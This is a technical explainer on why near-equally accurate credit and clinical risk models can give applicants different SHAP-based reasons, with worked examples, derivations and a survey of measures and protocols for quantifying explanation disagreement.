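# When equally accurate models give different reasons: explaining decisions in credit and healthcare

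## What an explanation of a model's decision is, and why there can be several

A bank turns down a loan application because a statistical model predicted that the applicant was too likely to default. The bank's explanation, which some countries require by law, is usually a short list of the factors that raised the predicted risk. For this applicant, low income is first on the list. If the bank had trained a different model on the same past loans, that model might have been just as accurate and led to the same refusal, but with a short credit history first on the list. The same can happen in hospitals, where two models that predict which patients are likely to die can be equally accurate over thousands of patients and still identify different risk factors for the same patient.

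Which list is right depends on what a list of this kind reports, and on what the applicant wants to know.

### From a record to a decision

A risk model takes in a record, which is one row of data about a person with an entry for each *feature*, such as income or the number of open accounts. Training fits a function *f* to past records with known outcomes, so that *f* turns a new record *x* into a score *f(x)*, here the estimated probability of default. The lender then refuses applicants whose score is above a chosen cut-off. It may also combine the score with other eligibility rules or a person's judgement, as *Implications of Model Indeterminacy for Explanations of Automated Decisions* (Brunet, Anderson and Zemel, 2022) points out, but an explanation of the model covers only the score.

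Developers test such models on people who were not in the training data. They often measure performance with the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which many papers shorten to AUC. For a model that predicts default, the AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen borrower who defaulted got a higher score than a randomly chosen borrower who repaid. Random scoring gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a model that ranks every defaulter above every repayer has an AUROC of 1. The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so halving all of them would not change it. It is also an average over pairs of people, and it does not depend on how the model arrived at any one person's score.

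### Attributions and the Shapley value

The most common kind of explanation gives each feature a number, called its *attribution*, that measures how far the feature pushed a single prediction up or down. In a linear model, which multiplies each feature by a fixed coefficient and adds up the results, the product for each feature can serve as its attribution. Using this product is an implicit choice to compare the person with someone whose value for that feature is zero, as Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022) note in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*. Predictions from neural networks and large collections of decision trees are harder to split into separate contributions, because the effect of one feature depends on the others.

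The Shapley value deals with this by averaging. It comes from game theory, where it divides a joint profit among workers: each gets credit for the extra profit she brings on joining a group, averaged over all the groups she could join. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, built on it the family of methods known as SHAP, with features in place of workers and the model's score in place of the profit. For a model with *M* features, the attribution of feature *k* is

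$$\phi_k(x)=\sum_{S\subseteq\{1,\dots,M\}\setminus\{k\}}\frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!}{M!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{k\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

where

$$v(S)=\mathbb{E}_{R\sim D}\bigl[f(x_S,R_{\bar S})\bigr].$$

*S* runs over every set of features that leaves out *k*. *v(S)* is the model's average score when the features in *S* have the person's own values and the rest have the values of somebody *R* drawn from a reference population *D*. The square bracket is therefore the change in the average score when we also fill in the person's own value of *k*. The fraction in front is a weight equal to the chance that exactly the features in *S* come before *k* when we fill in the features in random order.

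A bank's model might use only income and credit history, with an average score of 0.20 in the reference population. Filling in the applicant's income alone moves the average to 0.40, filling in credit history alone moves it to 0.25, and filling in both gives the applicant's actual score of 0.50. Income adds 0.20 if it comes first and 0.25 if it comes last, so its attribution is the average, 0.225. Credit history adds 0.05 or 0.10, so its attribution is 0.075. A second model might differ only in that income alone moves the average to 0.25 and credit history alone moves it to 0.40. The applicant's score is still 0.50 and the bank still refuses, but credit history's attribution is now 0.225 and income's is 0.075.

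In both cases the attributions add up to 0.30, the gap between the applicant's score and the average. Attributions always add up to this gap, which is why *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) interprets them as answers to the question of why the applicant got this score rather than the average one. Using a different population for the average changes the question. In *The Explanation Game*, Merrick and Taly (2019) give a real example from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lending site. Their model gave a high-income applicant a default score of 0.28, which meant refusal under a cut-off that accepts 15% of applications. Compared with all applicants (average score 0.14), the number of recently opened accounts had an attribution of 0.10, while credit score, income and debt-to-income ratio each had 0.00. Compared with accepted applicants only (average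 0.05), recently opened accounts still had the largest attribution, 0.11, but credit score and income rose to 0.02 each and debt-to-income ratio to 0.03. Merrick and Taly think the second comparison is more apt for somebody refused a loan, which seems right.

Shapley values also depend on how the missing values are filled in. The formula above draws them without regard to the known values, which gives *marginal* Shapley values. *Conditional* Shapley values draw them only from people who share the known values. Merrick and Taly show the difference with a toy model that recommends movers for hire based only on whether the applicant is male. For a man who is a good lifter, the marginal version gives 0.10 to sex and nothing to lifting. The conditional version gives each 0.05, because all the good lifters in the toy data are men, so knowing that somebody lifts well reveals his sex.

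Lundberg and Lee proved that, for a fixed *v*, only one set of additive attributions satisfies three reasonable-looking conditions. People sometimes misread this as proof that SHAP finds *the* explanation. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) stresses that the choice of *v* remains open and has consequences. Since *v* contains the model *f*, the theorem guarantees a unique answer only for a given model and reference population, so the same applicant can have more than one.

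### Many good models for one dataset

Models with about the same error can give different pictures of the data. The statistician Leo Breiman named this phenomenon after *Rashomon*, a film in which four witnesses report the same facts about a death but tell very different stories. In *Statistical Modeling* (2001), he asked the reader to imagine choosing the best five of 30 variables for a linear regression. There are about 140,000 possible choices, and generally many of the resulting equations come within 1% of the lowest error. Breiman wrote out three such equations as an illustration, and only one variable appears in more than one of them. He also trained a small neural network 100 times from different random starting points and found 32 distinct solutions. They had about equal error on test data, but each gave a different picture.

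The formal version needs a *loss* *L*, a number that grows as predictions get worse, and a class *F* of models under consideration, such as all decision trees up to a certain depth. If *f\** is the best model in the class, the *Rashomon set* for a tolerance ε is

$$\mathcal{R}(\varepsilon)=\{f\in\mathcal{F}: L(f)\le L(f^*)+\varepsilon\}.$$

If the best loss is 0.300 and the tolerance is 0.005, the set contains every model in the class with a loss of 0.305 or less. *Can we Agree?* (2023) defines the set this way, as does *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019), which measures the loss on the training data. *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (2018) instead measures the tolerance from a reference model chosen in advance, such as a flowchart that an emergency room already uses. In *Systemizing Multiplicity* (2025), a review of 80 papers, Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi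 loosen the definition further, counting models as equivalent if they come close on every measure a developer cares about.

How many models qualify, and how much their explanations vary, depends on choices that someone must justify. A generous tolerance for differences in accuracy lets in models that a developer would have good reason to reject, and differences between their explanations and those of better models are uninteresting. Brunet and colleagues use a practical test that suits the purpose better. They treat models as near-equivalent when nobody could justify using one over another.

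Different kinds of model can predict loan default about equally well while relying on different features. Rudin, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models*, trained seven kinds of model on loan-default data from the credit-scoring company FICO. Logistic regression reached an AUROC of 0.801, a support vector machine 0.799 and boosted decision trees 0.789, each with a margin of more than 0.02 either way. They then scrambled one feature at a time to see how much each model depended on it. Scrambling an external risk estimate raised the loss of the boosted trees by 18% and that of logistic regression by 2%. Scrambling a measure of revolving debt raised the losses by 3% and 23% respectively. These figures measure reliance across the whole dataset, not the reasons for any one applicant's decision, but they make it unlikely that the two models' reasons would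 match.

Near-equivalent models can also disagree about the decision itself, so that one refuses an applicant whom another accepts. Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, distinguish this from the case where models make the same prediction from different features. The second case is easier to miss because comparing decisions will never reveal it. Its most extreme form is a *contradiction*, where a feature has a positive attribution under one model and a negative one under another for the same person.

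### Where disagreement comes from

Even a single model can yield two different lists of reasons for the same case. *An Empirical Evaluation of the Rashomon Effect in Explainable Machine Learning* (Müller, Toborek and colleagues, 2023) groups the differences between two explanations of one case according to what stays the same.

| What differs | What stays the same | Name | Other names in the literature |
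|---|---|---|---|
| The model | The explanation method | Inter-model variation | Explanatory multiplicity, solution diversity |
| The explanation method | The model | Disagreement between methods | The disagreement problem |
| Only the random sampling inside the method | The model and the method | Run-to-run variation | Explanation multiplicity, numerical stability |

The terminology is inconsistent across papers. Brunet and colleagues use "explanatory multiplicity" for differences between models, and Ganesh and colleagues use "explanation multiplicity" in the same sense. However, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, use "explanation multiplicity" for differences between repeated runs of one explanation procedure.

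The marginal and conditional values for the hiring model already showed two methods disagreeing about one model. Results can also vary between runs of the same method. An exact Shapley value requires going through every subset of the other features. With 20 features, that is 524,288 subsets for each attribution, so software usually takes a random sample of subsets, of reference people, or of both, and the sample changes from run to run. In an example from Hwang and colleagues using German credit data, one run on a refused applicant ranked credit amount, existing credit lines and loan duration highest. A second run, with the same model and applicant, replaced all three with savings, checking account status and credit history.

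That is alarming for the applicant, but it is largely a problem of estimation. Müller and colleagues found that repeated explanations generally became more similar as the number of samples rose, and some algorithms compute marginal Shapley values exactly for linear models and tree ensembles, given a fixed reference sample. More computing does not remove inter-model variation, the subject here, because each model's attributions can be exactly right for that model. Measuring this variation still requires controlling sampling noise. On the larger datasets that Hwang and colleagues tested, rerunning the explanation generally changed it more than retraining the model did, so a careless researcher could mistake noise for a real difference between models.

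### Three questions behind a request for reasons

Someone who asks why they were refused a loan may want to know why this model gave them their score, what they could change to get the loan, or what causes people to default. Attributions directly address only the first question.

An explanation method has to fit the question it is used to answer. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, trained a logistic regression on LendingClub data and ranked each applicant's features twice, once by marginal and once by conditional Shapley values. They then set the top-ranked features to the population average one after another. Predicted risk fell far more when they followed the marginal ranking. Conditional values also assign importance to correlated features that the model may ignore, and changing an ignored feature does not change the score.

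Applicants cannot use this experiment as advice, because nobody can set their income to the average and an attribution does not show which direction of change would help. Suppose a model puts the risk of a small loan at 0.10, that of a $20,000 loan at 0.30 and that of a $25,000 loan at 0.25, perhaps because only well-off people in the data borrowed $25,000. Against a reference population of small borrowers, an applicant for $20,000 gets an attribution of +0.20 for loan size, yet asking for $25,000 would lower the predicted risk. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that, for models as flexible as typical neural networks and without further assumptions, SHAP values cannot guarantee better than random guessing about whether raising a feature raises or lowers the output. The result does not apply to linear models. For other models, the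 paper recommends changing the input and running the model again, many times if necessary.

A model can predict defaults well without capturing what causes them. A record of calls from a debt collector would predict default very well, because default brings on the calls, but blocking the calls would not prevent any defaults. A model can also give little weight to a real cause. If losing a job leads to missed payments and missed payments lead to default, job loss adds little to a model that already includes missed payments, although preventing the job loss would have prevented the default. Flaxman, Carr and colleagues (2026), in *FADO*, built small artificial datasets with both of these structures, so that they knew the true causes. SHAP gave high importance to the consequence of the outcome and low importance to the indirect cause. The mismatch is not a defect in SHAP. Raskutti, Sankaran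 and Ye (2026), in *Null importance*, argue that a feature's relevance to a fitted function, to prediction and to the outcome itself are different quantities, which coincide only under particular assumptions. Breiman had made the same point about ordinary regression, writing that the conclusions "are about the model's mechanism, and not about nature's mechanism."

Attributions can still help researchers find candidates for further tests. In a simulation by Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 40 of 1,000 genes determined the response to a drug, and ranking genes by either kind of Shapley value found more of the 40 than a random ranking would. The conditional version did better because it spreads credit over correlated genes, which helps in this kind of search.

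Whether a rival model's list of reasons matters to the refused applicant therefore depends on what the applicant wants to know. If the question is why the bank's model gave this score, the rival list doesn't matter, because the bank used only its own model and a faithful explanation of that model remains correct whatever list another would have produced. For someone planning to reapply, the rival list matters if the bank may have replaced its model by then. For someone who wants to learn what causes default, the difference between the lists of two equally accurate models is a reason to trust neither without other evidence.

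## Why equally accurate models give different reasons

Equally accurate models can give different reasons because data often contain the same information more than once. If people with high incomes also tend to pay their bills on time, a model can predict repayment from income, payment history or any mixture of the two. Its predictions will hardly change, but its attributions will, because they depend on which feature the model uses.

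### One applicant and four models

Suppose a lender has only these two features, and their correlation is 0.95. The lender has *standardised* both (rescaled them to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1). The outcome measures how well each borrower repaid, and equals half of income plus half of payment history plus random noise with a variance of 1. The lender's model multiplies each feature by a weight and adds the results to get a score, and the lender refuses anyone who scores below −1. A high score is good here, unlike the default scores above, so a negative attribution counts against the applicant.

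The best weights are (0.5, 0.5). Their mean squared error, which is the average squared gap between score and outcome, is 1, all of it noise that no model can predict. If the weights differ from the best ones by *d₁* and *d₂*, and ρ is the correlation, the error is

$$\text{MSE}=1+d_1^2+d_2^2+2\rho\,d_1d_2.$$

If we move weight *t* from payment history to income, then *d₁* = *t* and *d₂* = −*t*, so the error rises by 2(1−ρ)*t*², which is 0.1*t*² here. Moving 0.5 raises the error by 0.025 and gives a model that ignores payment history. Moving 0.7 raises the error by 0.049 and makes the weight on payment history negative.

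Suppose an applicant has an income of −2 and a payment history of −1.8. In a linear model with standardised features, a feature's marginal Shapley value is its weight times its value.

| Weights (income, payment history) | Error if correlation is 0.95 | Error if correlation is 0 | Applicant's attributions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5) | 1.000 | 1.000 | (−1.0, −0.9) | −1.90 |
| (1, 0) | 1.025 | 1.500 | (−2.0, 0) | −2.00 |
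| (0, 1) | 1.025 | 1.500 | (0, −1.8) | −1.80 |
| (1.2, −0.2) | 1.049 | 1.980 | (−2.4, +0.36) | −2.04 |

All four models lead to a refusal, with similar scores. The income-only and history-only models have exactly the same expected error, so no amount of test data could show that either is more accurate, yet their reasons have nothing in common. With weights of (1.2, −0.2), the applicant's poor payment history raises the score by 0.36, which contradicts the history-only model's explanation and would be hard for a lender to defend to the applicant.

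The errors are so close because the models differ only on people whose income and payment history diverge, and there are few such people when the correlation is 0.95. These people can get different decisions as well as different reasons. An applicant at (−1.2, −0.8) would be refused a loan under the income-only model, with a score of −1.2, but would get one under the history-only model, with a score of −0.8.

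If the two features are uncorrelated, the same changes of weight increase the error much more. The income-only model's error is then 1.5, no better than giving everybody a score of 0, and the model with opposite signs does even worse. Our applicant's attributions would be the same as before, but the models would no longer be equally accurate. Even with the best possible weight on income, a model without payment history would have an error of 1.25, compared with 1.024 when the correlation is 0.95.

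Conditional Shapley values would hide most of the difference between the models. If the features are jointly normal, our applicant's conditional values are about (−1.15, −0.86) under the income-only model and (−0.95, −0.85) under the history-only model. But as in the hiring example, conditional values also give a large attribution to a feature the model doesn't use. For tree models on tabular data, *Local Additive Feature Attribution* recommends using marginal values by default and discussing conditional values where the correlation is structural and meaningful. Even with conditional values, the two models can rank the reasons differently. For an applicant at (−2, −2), the income-only model gives (−1.05, −0.95) and the history-only model gives (−0.95, −1.05).

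### How far a weight can move

The example generalises easily. We want to know how far the weight on income can move within the Rashomon set for a tolerance ε. For any change *d₁*, the cheapest response is to change the other weight by *d₂* = −ρ*d₁*, so that payment history makes up for as much of the change as it can. Putting this into the formula for the error leaves an increase of (1−ρ²)*d₁*², and therefore

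$$|d_1|\le\sqrt{\frac{\varepsilon}{1-\rho^2}}.$$

With ε = 0.025 and no correlation, the weight on income can move by 0.16 either way, ranging from 0.34 to 0.66. With a correlation of 0.95, it can move by 0.51 either way, ranging from just below 0 to just above 1. The same formula covers models with more features if ρ² stands for the share of a feature's variance that all the others can predict. A feature can therefore have a very uncertain weight without being strongly correlated with any single other feature.

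Brunet and colleagues carried out this kind of analysis for ridge regression, which adds to the error a penalty of α times the sum of the squared weights. They show that the Rashomon set is then an ellipsoid around the best weights. For an independent feature *k* with mean square *s²*, the weight can lie anywhere in an interval of width

$$2\sqrt{\frac{\varepsilon}{s^2+\alpha}}.$$

With *s²* = 1 and no penalty, this is the result above for ρ = 0. They also show that the interval widens as the covariance between two features grows. Their attribution is also the weight times the feature's value, so a contradiction is possible exactly when the interval includes both positive and negative weights.

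When features are independent, a weight's sign can change mostly when its best value is near zero, so the feature mattered little anyway. When features are correlated, the weights of important features can change sign too. In our example, reversing the sign of a weight of 0.5 raises the loss by at least 0.25 without correlation, but by as little as 0.024 with a correlation of 0.95. A ridge penalty reduces the problem somewhat. With α = 0.1 and the same tolerance of 0.025, the weight on income can move by up to 0.30 instead of 0.51. However, the range narrows because the lender prefers small weights, not because of anything in the data.

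Whether 0.025 is a small difference depends on the noise. With a noise variance of 1, the lender would need about 650 test applicants for the gap between the best model and the income-only model to reach two standard errors. With a noise variance of 0.01, about 15 would be enough. Loan defaults and deaths are hard to predict even with good data, so credit and clinical models are usually closer to the noisy case.

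Rudin and colleagues describe a less direct effect of noise. Noisy outcomes make it easier to overfit, so developers who notice the overfitting switch to a simpler class of models, in which a larger fraction of models tend to be nearly as accurate as the best one. Many models can also be about equally accurate when there is little noise, as with the MNIST images of handwritten digits, where almost any method does well because the digit classes are far apart.

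### What decides which model the lender gets

The derivation gives the range of models that a lender could accept, but not which one the lender will end up with. Ordinary linear regression on a fixed dataset always gives the same model, so something in the data or the training process has to vary for the lender to get a different one.

Fitted weights vary less when the sample is larger. With 100 past loans, each weight in our example has a standard error of about 0.32, compared with 0.10 if the features were uncorrelated, and the weight on income would be negative about 6% of the time. With 10,000 loans, the standard error falls to 0.03 and a negative weight on income is practically impossible. *Can we Agree?* likewise finds that explanations from different models in a Rashomon set converge as the sample grows.

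But more data doesn't always settle the order of the reasons. With 1,000 loans, the difference between the two fitted weights has a standard error of 0.2. If the best weights are 0.9 and 0.1, the fitted weights will almost always be in the same order. If both are 0.5, either fitted weight is equally likely to be the larger one, no matter how many loans the lender collects, although the gap between them shrinks as the number of loans grows.

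Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, found the same pattern in boosted trees trained with 50 different seeds on a breast cancer dataset. They ranked features by average SHAP values over all patients. Two measures of cell size with a correlation of 0.98 and similar importance swapped places between seeds 48% of the time. Another pair, with a correlation of 0.82 but clearly different importance, swapped only 2% of the time. Part of the instability came from using a different test set for each seed. With a fixed test set, the number of unstable pairs fell from 162 to 102 out of 435.

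Their credit example needs some caution. They describe a model in which SHAP can rank income first in about half of 20 retrainings and debt-to-income ratio first in the other half. When they simulated a lender's data in which these two features had a correlation of 0.99, the order flipped 8% of the time. Income and credit score, with a correlation of 0.98, never swapped places because one was clearly more important. High correlation makes a flip possible, but correlation alone is a poor predictor of how often flips happen.

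Data from lenders and hospitals often have both rare outcomes and missing values. These problems have much the same effect as a small sample, because they leave less information to choose between models. In artificial data with a correlation of 0.8, Caraker and colleagues found that 7 of 20 correlated pairs had an unstable order when the two outcomes were equally common, and all 20 did when one outcome was five times as common as the other. In a similar test with a correlation of 0.9, deleting 10% of the values at random raised the number of unstable pairs from 12 to 20.

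**The random seed.** Most modern training methods use random numbers, which are determined by a number called the seed. In boosted trees, a small random difference can grow because each new tree corrects the errors left by earlier ones. If the first tree happens to split on income, it accounts for much of the information that income and payment history share. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) argue in *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations* that this gives income a slight advantage in later trees too, so importance builds up on whichever feature came first.

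To test this, they used artificial data with five equally important features and a correlation of 0.9. The largest feature's share of the importance grew as they added trees to a single model, but stayed flat when they spread the same number of trees over independently trained models and averaged the results. This is good evidence for the mechanism, but the effect is smaller than the simplest theory predicts. At a correlation of 0.95, the theory in *The Attribution Impossibility* predicts that the first feature gets about ten times as many splits as the others. The measured ratio was between 1.3 and 2.6, depending on tree depth.

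The seed matters only if training involves random steps. When Caraker and colleagues turned off the random sampling of rows and columns, all 50 seeds gave identical rankings. When they instead kept the seed fixed and trained each model on a different 80% of the rows, 45 pairs of features had an unstable order, compared with 67 when only the seed changed. A bank that fixes its seed can therefore reproduce its explanations, but they may still change when it retrains the model on updated data.

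**Hyperparameters** are the settings a developer chooses before training, such as the depth of trees or the strength of a penalty. Suppose ordinary regression on a sample gives weights of (0.9, 0.1). On the same sample, a ridge penalty of 0.1 changes them to about (0.61, 0.34) and raises the training error by only 0.01. Our applicant's attributions change from (−1.8, −0.18) to (−1.22, −0.62).

*Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels* (2025) isolates this cause by training logistic regressions with different penalty strengths on one split of the data. Computing SHAP values for these models involves no random sampling, so any difference between the explanations must come from the models. Tuning is unlikely to remove the effect of the seed. Caraker and colleagues tried 27 combinations of settings for boosted trees on artificial data, and at a correlation of 0.9 the order of equally important features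 still flipped at least 47% of the time.

Equally accurate models can give different reasons because they belong to different classes. In an additive model, each feature's contribution is independent of the other features, while in a decision tree, the effect of a low income can depend entirely on which branch the applicant is in. Rudin and colleagues found that a seven-leaf tree and an additive model with no interactions between features were both about 72% accurate on the FICO loan data. A two-layer additive model had the best AUROC in their comparison, at 0.806. It relied most on the number of recent credit inquiries and hardly used the measure of revolving debt that was most important in logistic regression.

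*Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) made 93,510 pairwise comparisons on 24 datasets and concludes that model class is the structural reason why models with equivalent predictions give different explanations. If that is right, researchers who vary only the random seed will underestimate how much explanations could differ.

**Preprocessing.** Developers also decide how to represent the features before training. If the lender rounds both features to whole numbers, our applicant's values change from (−2, −1.8) to (−2, −2), and the best model's two attributions become equal. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) tested grouping numerical values into bands and found that AUROC changed by at most 0.004, while most cases' attributions changed by more than the noise in the explanation method. A model that receives an income band instead of an exact income is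 using different information, so a change in its attributions isn't necessarily a fault.

Preprocessing can also be abused. *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* (2025) shows that re-encoding data can hide the importance of a protected feature, such as age or race, with little effect on the predictions.

Some changes to the data have little effect on explanations. *The Hidden Cost of Resampling* (2026) added artificial examples of the rarer outcome to a German credit dataset, a common way to deal with imbalance. The ranking of features by average SHAP value barely changed (rank correlation 0.96), although the predicted probabilities became less reliable. This result comes from one dataset, and explanations for individual applicants can change even when the averages are stable.

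### The same prediction with a different slope

A linear model uses the same weights for every applicant, but a neural network's score can respond strongly to income for some applicants and hardly at all for others. Two networks can therefore give an applicant the same score and still differ in how that score would change if the applicant's features changed.

Brunet and colleagues demonstrated this by training 200 small neural networks on an artificial dataset with two features, changing only the random seed. They kept the best six, which had validation accuracies between 93.3% and 93.6%. Across the range of the two features, they measured how much the networks' predictions disagreed and how similar their *gradients* were. A gradient lists how fast the score changes as each feature increases. They compared gradients by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two gradients point in the same direction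 and 0 when they are at right angles. In our example the gradients are the weights, so the income-only and history-only models have a similarity of 0 for every applicant.

The networks' predictions differed most in regions with little data, but how much they differed was a poor guide to where the gradients disagreed. At one point the paper highlights, the networks made nearly the same prediction while their gradients pointed in very different directions. The boundary between the two decisions also differed considerably between some networks, so advice about how to cross it could work for one network and fail for another.

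Shapley values measure larger changes than gradients do, but they also depend on the shape of the function, so they too can differ between equally accurate models. The same paper's experiments on real credit data are meant to show how common the problem is, which cannot be determined from six networks trained on made-up data.

### Which source of randomness matters most

A seed usually controls several things at once. Apicella and colleagues separated three of them: the initial weights of a neural network, the order in which it receives the training data, and *dropout*, which switches off random parts of the network during training to prevent overfitting. They varied one at a time, and then all three together. For each combination of source of randomness, dataset and batch size (the number of examples the network processes at each step), they trained 100 networks, or 8,000 in total. The table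 gives the mean accuracy and standard deviation, in per cent, for a batch size of 32. The first three datasets are tabular and the last two contain images.

| What varied | Spoken letters | Handwritten digits | Waveforms | CIFAR-10 | Fashion-MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial weights | 86.2 ± 1.6 | 95.4 ± 0.6 | 84.5 ± 1.3 | 86.7 ± 0.3 | 93.0 ± 0.2 |
| Data order | 86.4 ± 1.2 | 95.8 ± 0.3 | 83.2 ± 1.2 | 86.6 ± 0.3 | 92.9 ± 0.2 |
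| Dropout | 86.3 ± 0.9 | 95.8 ± 0.3 | 83.2 ± 1.0 | 86.8 ± 0.3 | 92.9 ± 0.2 |
| All three | 86.4 ± 1.5 | 95.4 ± 0.6 | 84.3 ± 1.2 | 86.7 ± 0.4 | 93.1 ± 0.2 |

The study compared explanations by counting how many of the most important features were shared by pairs of near-equivalent networks that predicted the same class for the same case. It used four attribution methods, none of which was SHAP. Overlap was generally lowest when the networks differed only in their initial weights, and about as low when they also differed in data order and dropout. Networks that differed only in data order or only in dropout shared more of their top features. This gap was clear on the tabular datasets and much weaker on the images. The study can't determine why, because it used a different kind of network for each type of data.

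On the tabular data, explanations varied more when there were fewer good models to choose from. Different initial weights spread the accuracies more widely, so fewer networks came within a given tolerance of the best, but those few disagreed more in both their predictions and their explanations. Predictions also varied much more on one image dataset than on the other. For as many as half of the CIFAR-10 test images, at least two near-equivalent networks gave different labels, while for Fashion-MNIST the figure was typically below 20%.

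The effect of the seed also depends on whether a model has a choice of features. Loncour, Bogaert and Standaert (2026), in *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness*, trained 200 language models with different seeds to sort ten-word sentences by whether they contained the name "John" or "James". The explanations from the 100 models they compared, all perfectly accurate, were almost identical because only one word in each sentence was useful. They then replaced "James" with random words, so that the absence of "John" was the only sign of the second class. Accuracy stayed perfect, but for sentences in that class, the average correlation between one model's explanation and the mean of the others fell to about 0.7.

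## Measuring how far explanations differ

To measure how often the reasons given to a person would change with the model, researchers need a way to score the difference between two explanations. The choice of score matters a great deal because two explanations can be close by one measure and far apart by another.

### Two explanations of one refusal

Suppose two near-equivalent models give a refused applicant the same default score, 0.23 above the average, with the attributions below. A positive attribution raises the predicted risk.

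| Feature | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Income | +0.10 | +0.09 |
| Payment history | +0.09 | +0.10 |
| Debt ratio | +0.03 | −0.01 |
| Recent inquiries | +0.02 | +0.03 |
| Age of accounts | −0.01 | +0.02 |

The simplest measure is the Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared differences. Here it is 0.053, which looks small next to attributions of 0.10, although the applicant would notice the change. The leading reason is income under model A and payment history under model B, and debt ratio goes from the third-largest reason for the refusal to a point in the applicant's favour. The swap at the top would give a distance of only 0.014 on its own. If model B's attribution for income were instead twice model A's and the others were the same, the distance would be 0.10, even though both lists would have the same reasons in the same order.

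People who work with explanations mostly compare the lists of features. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists at US technology and finance companies about when two explanations disagree. Twenty-one mentioned differences in the top features, 19 mentioned differences in sign and 18 mentioned differences in order. Twenty-four thought the raw values were not comparable, but they were thinking of different explanation methods, whose outputs are on different scales. That objection doesn't apply to SHAP values from two models that both output probabilities. The better reason to compare lists is that people are usually shown only the top few features.

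To compare lists, we rank the features by the size of their attributions, ignoring the sign. Model A's order is income, payment history, debt ratio, inquiries, age of accounts. Model B's is payment history, income, inquiries, age of accounts, debt ratio. The table shows four common measures for the top one, two and three features.

| Measure | Definition | Top 1 | Top 2 | Top 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
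| Signed top-k disagreement | 1 if the two top-k sets differ in any feature or sign, otherwise 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Contradiction | 1 if any feature in either top k has opposite signs in the two explanations, otherwise 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Sign agreement | Share of the k places taken by features that are in both top-k sets with the same sign | 0 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Top-k Jaccard distance | 1 minus the number of shared features divided by the number of distinct features in the two sets | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

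Brunet and colleagues introduced signed disagreement and the contradiction measure, and took sign agreement from Krishna and colleagues. Averaging signed disagreement over every pair of near-equivalent models (4,950 pairs for 100 models) gives the probability that switching models would change a person's top-k reasons. For the top three reasons, this probability was above 35% in all of Brunet and colleagues' credit and insurance experiments. The contradiction rate is the contradiction measure averaged in the same way.

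None of the four measures registers the order within the top k, so the top two features appear to agree perfectly even though they have swapped places. *Rank-biased overlap* (RBO) does take account of order. It finds the share of features *A*ₗ that the two lists have in common among their first *l* entries, and averages these shares with more weight on the top of the list. For lists of *d* features, Hwang and colleagues define it as

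$$\text{RBO}=(1-p)\sum_{l=1}^{d}p^{\,l-1}A_l+p^{\,d}A_d,\qquad p=1-\frac{1}{d}.$$

In the example, the shares are 0, 1, 2/3, 3/4 and 1, and *p* is 0.8, so RBO is 0.73 and the distance, 1 − RBO, is 0.27. This distance is larger than it sounds, because both lists contain the same five features and even completely reversing their order would give only 0.47.

Top-k measures also depend on the number of features. Krishna and colleagues compared the top five of seven features on one dataset, where any two lists must share at least three. With 20 features, two unrelated top-three lists would contain the same features only once in 1,140 times. Disagreement rates from different datasets are therefore hard to compare.

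Some researchers want small changes among unimportant features to count for less. *Can we Agree?* multiplies the size of each attribution by the feature's average importance before comparing models. It found that explanations varied strongly when models were trained on fewer than 128 examples. The measure is suited to checking whether models agree on the main features, but it ignores signs, so it would miss cases where models disagree about whether a feature raises or lowers the prediction.

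Müller and colleagues compared up to 100 neural networks per dataset whose outputs were nearly indistinguishable. They found that distances and top-k measures usually gave very different estimates of how far the explanations differed. Which showed the larger difference depended on the dataset and the explanation method, so Euclidean distance does not always make explanations look more stable than they are. Scaling may explain part of this, because for two of the methods, including SHAP, the researchers divided distances by the largest one observed.

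### Separating a change of model from noise

If the software draws new random samples for each model, sampling noise gets mixed up with inter-model variation.

One solution is to compute the values exactly, as the gene-panel study did for logistic regressions. Brunet and colleagues instead used the same samples for every model. A Shapley value is linear in the model, and so is their estimate of it when the samples are fixed. The difference between two estimated explanations is therefore an estimate of the attributions for *f* − *f′*, the gap between the two models' scores. If the models agree everywhere, the estimated difference is zero, whatever the samples. Otherwise some noise remains, but it depends only on the gap.

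Hwang and colleagues wanted to measure both sources, so they gave each its own seed. Their *dual-seed protocol* works as follows.

1. Divide the dataset into five parts, tune and train the model on four of them, and explain the predictions for everyone in the fifth.
2. To measure inter-model variation, train the model with five different seeds and explain each version with the same explainer seed.
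3. To measure run-to-run variation, keep one trained model and explain it five times, each time with a new reference sample of 100 people.
4. For each source, compare the five explanations of each person in pairs, which gives ten pairs. Compute the Euclidean distance, the top-3 Jaccard distance and 1 − RBO for each pair.
5. Report the percentage of pairs whose distance is above a threshold taken from randomised explanations.

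The randomised explanations are meant to show how large a distance has to be before it matters. For Euclidean distance, Hwang and colleagues imagine a total attribution of *T* = 0.4 divided at random among *d* features, with an average share ρ going to a dominant group of *r* features. A number κ controls how closely each random division follows the average one. The typical distance between two such divisions is

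$$T\sqrt{\frac{2}{\kappa+1}\Bigl(1-\sum_{j}s_j^2\Bigr)},$$

where *s*ⱼ is the average share of feature *j*, equal to ρ/*r* inside the dominant group and (1−ρ)/(*d*−*r*) outside it.

They set *r* to a third of the features, rounded down, and tried values of ρ from 0.6 to 0.8 and of κ from 5 to 15. They took the smallest result as the threshold. With five features it is 0.084, so our two explanations, at 0.053, would count as stable.

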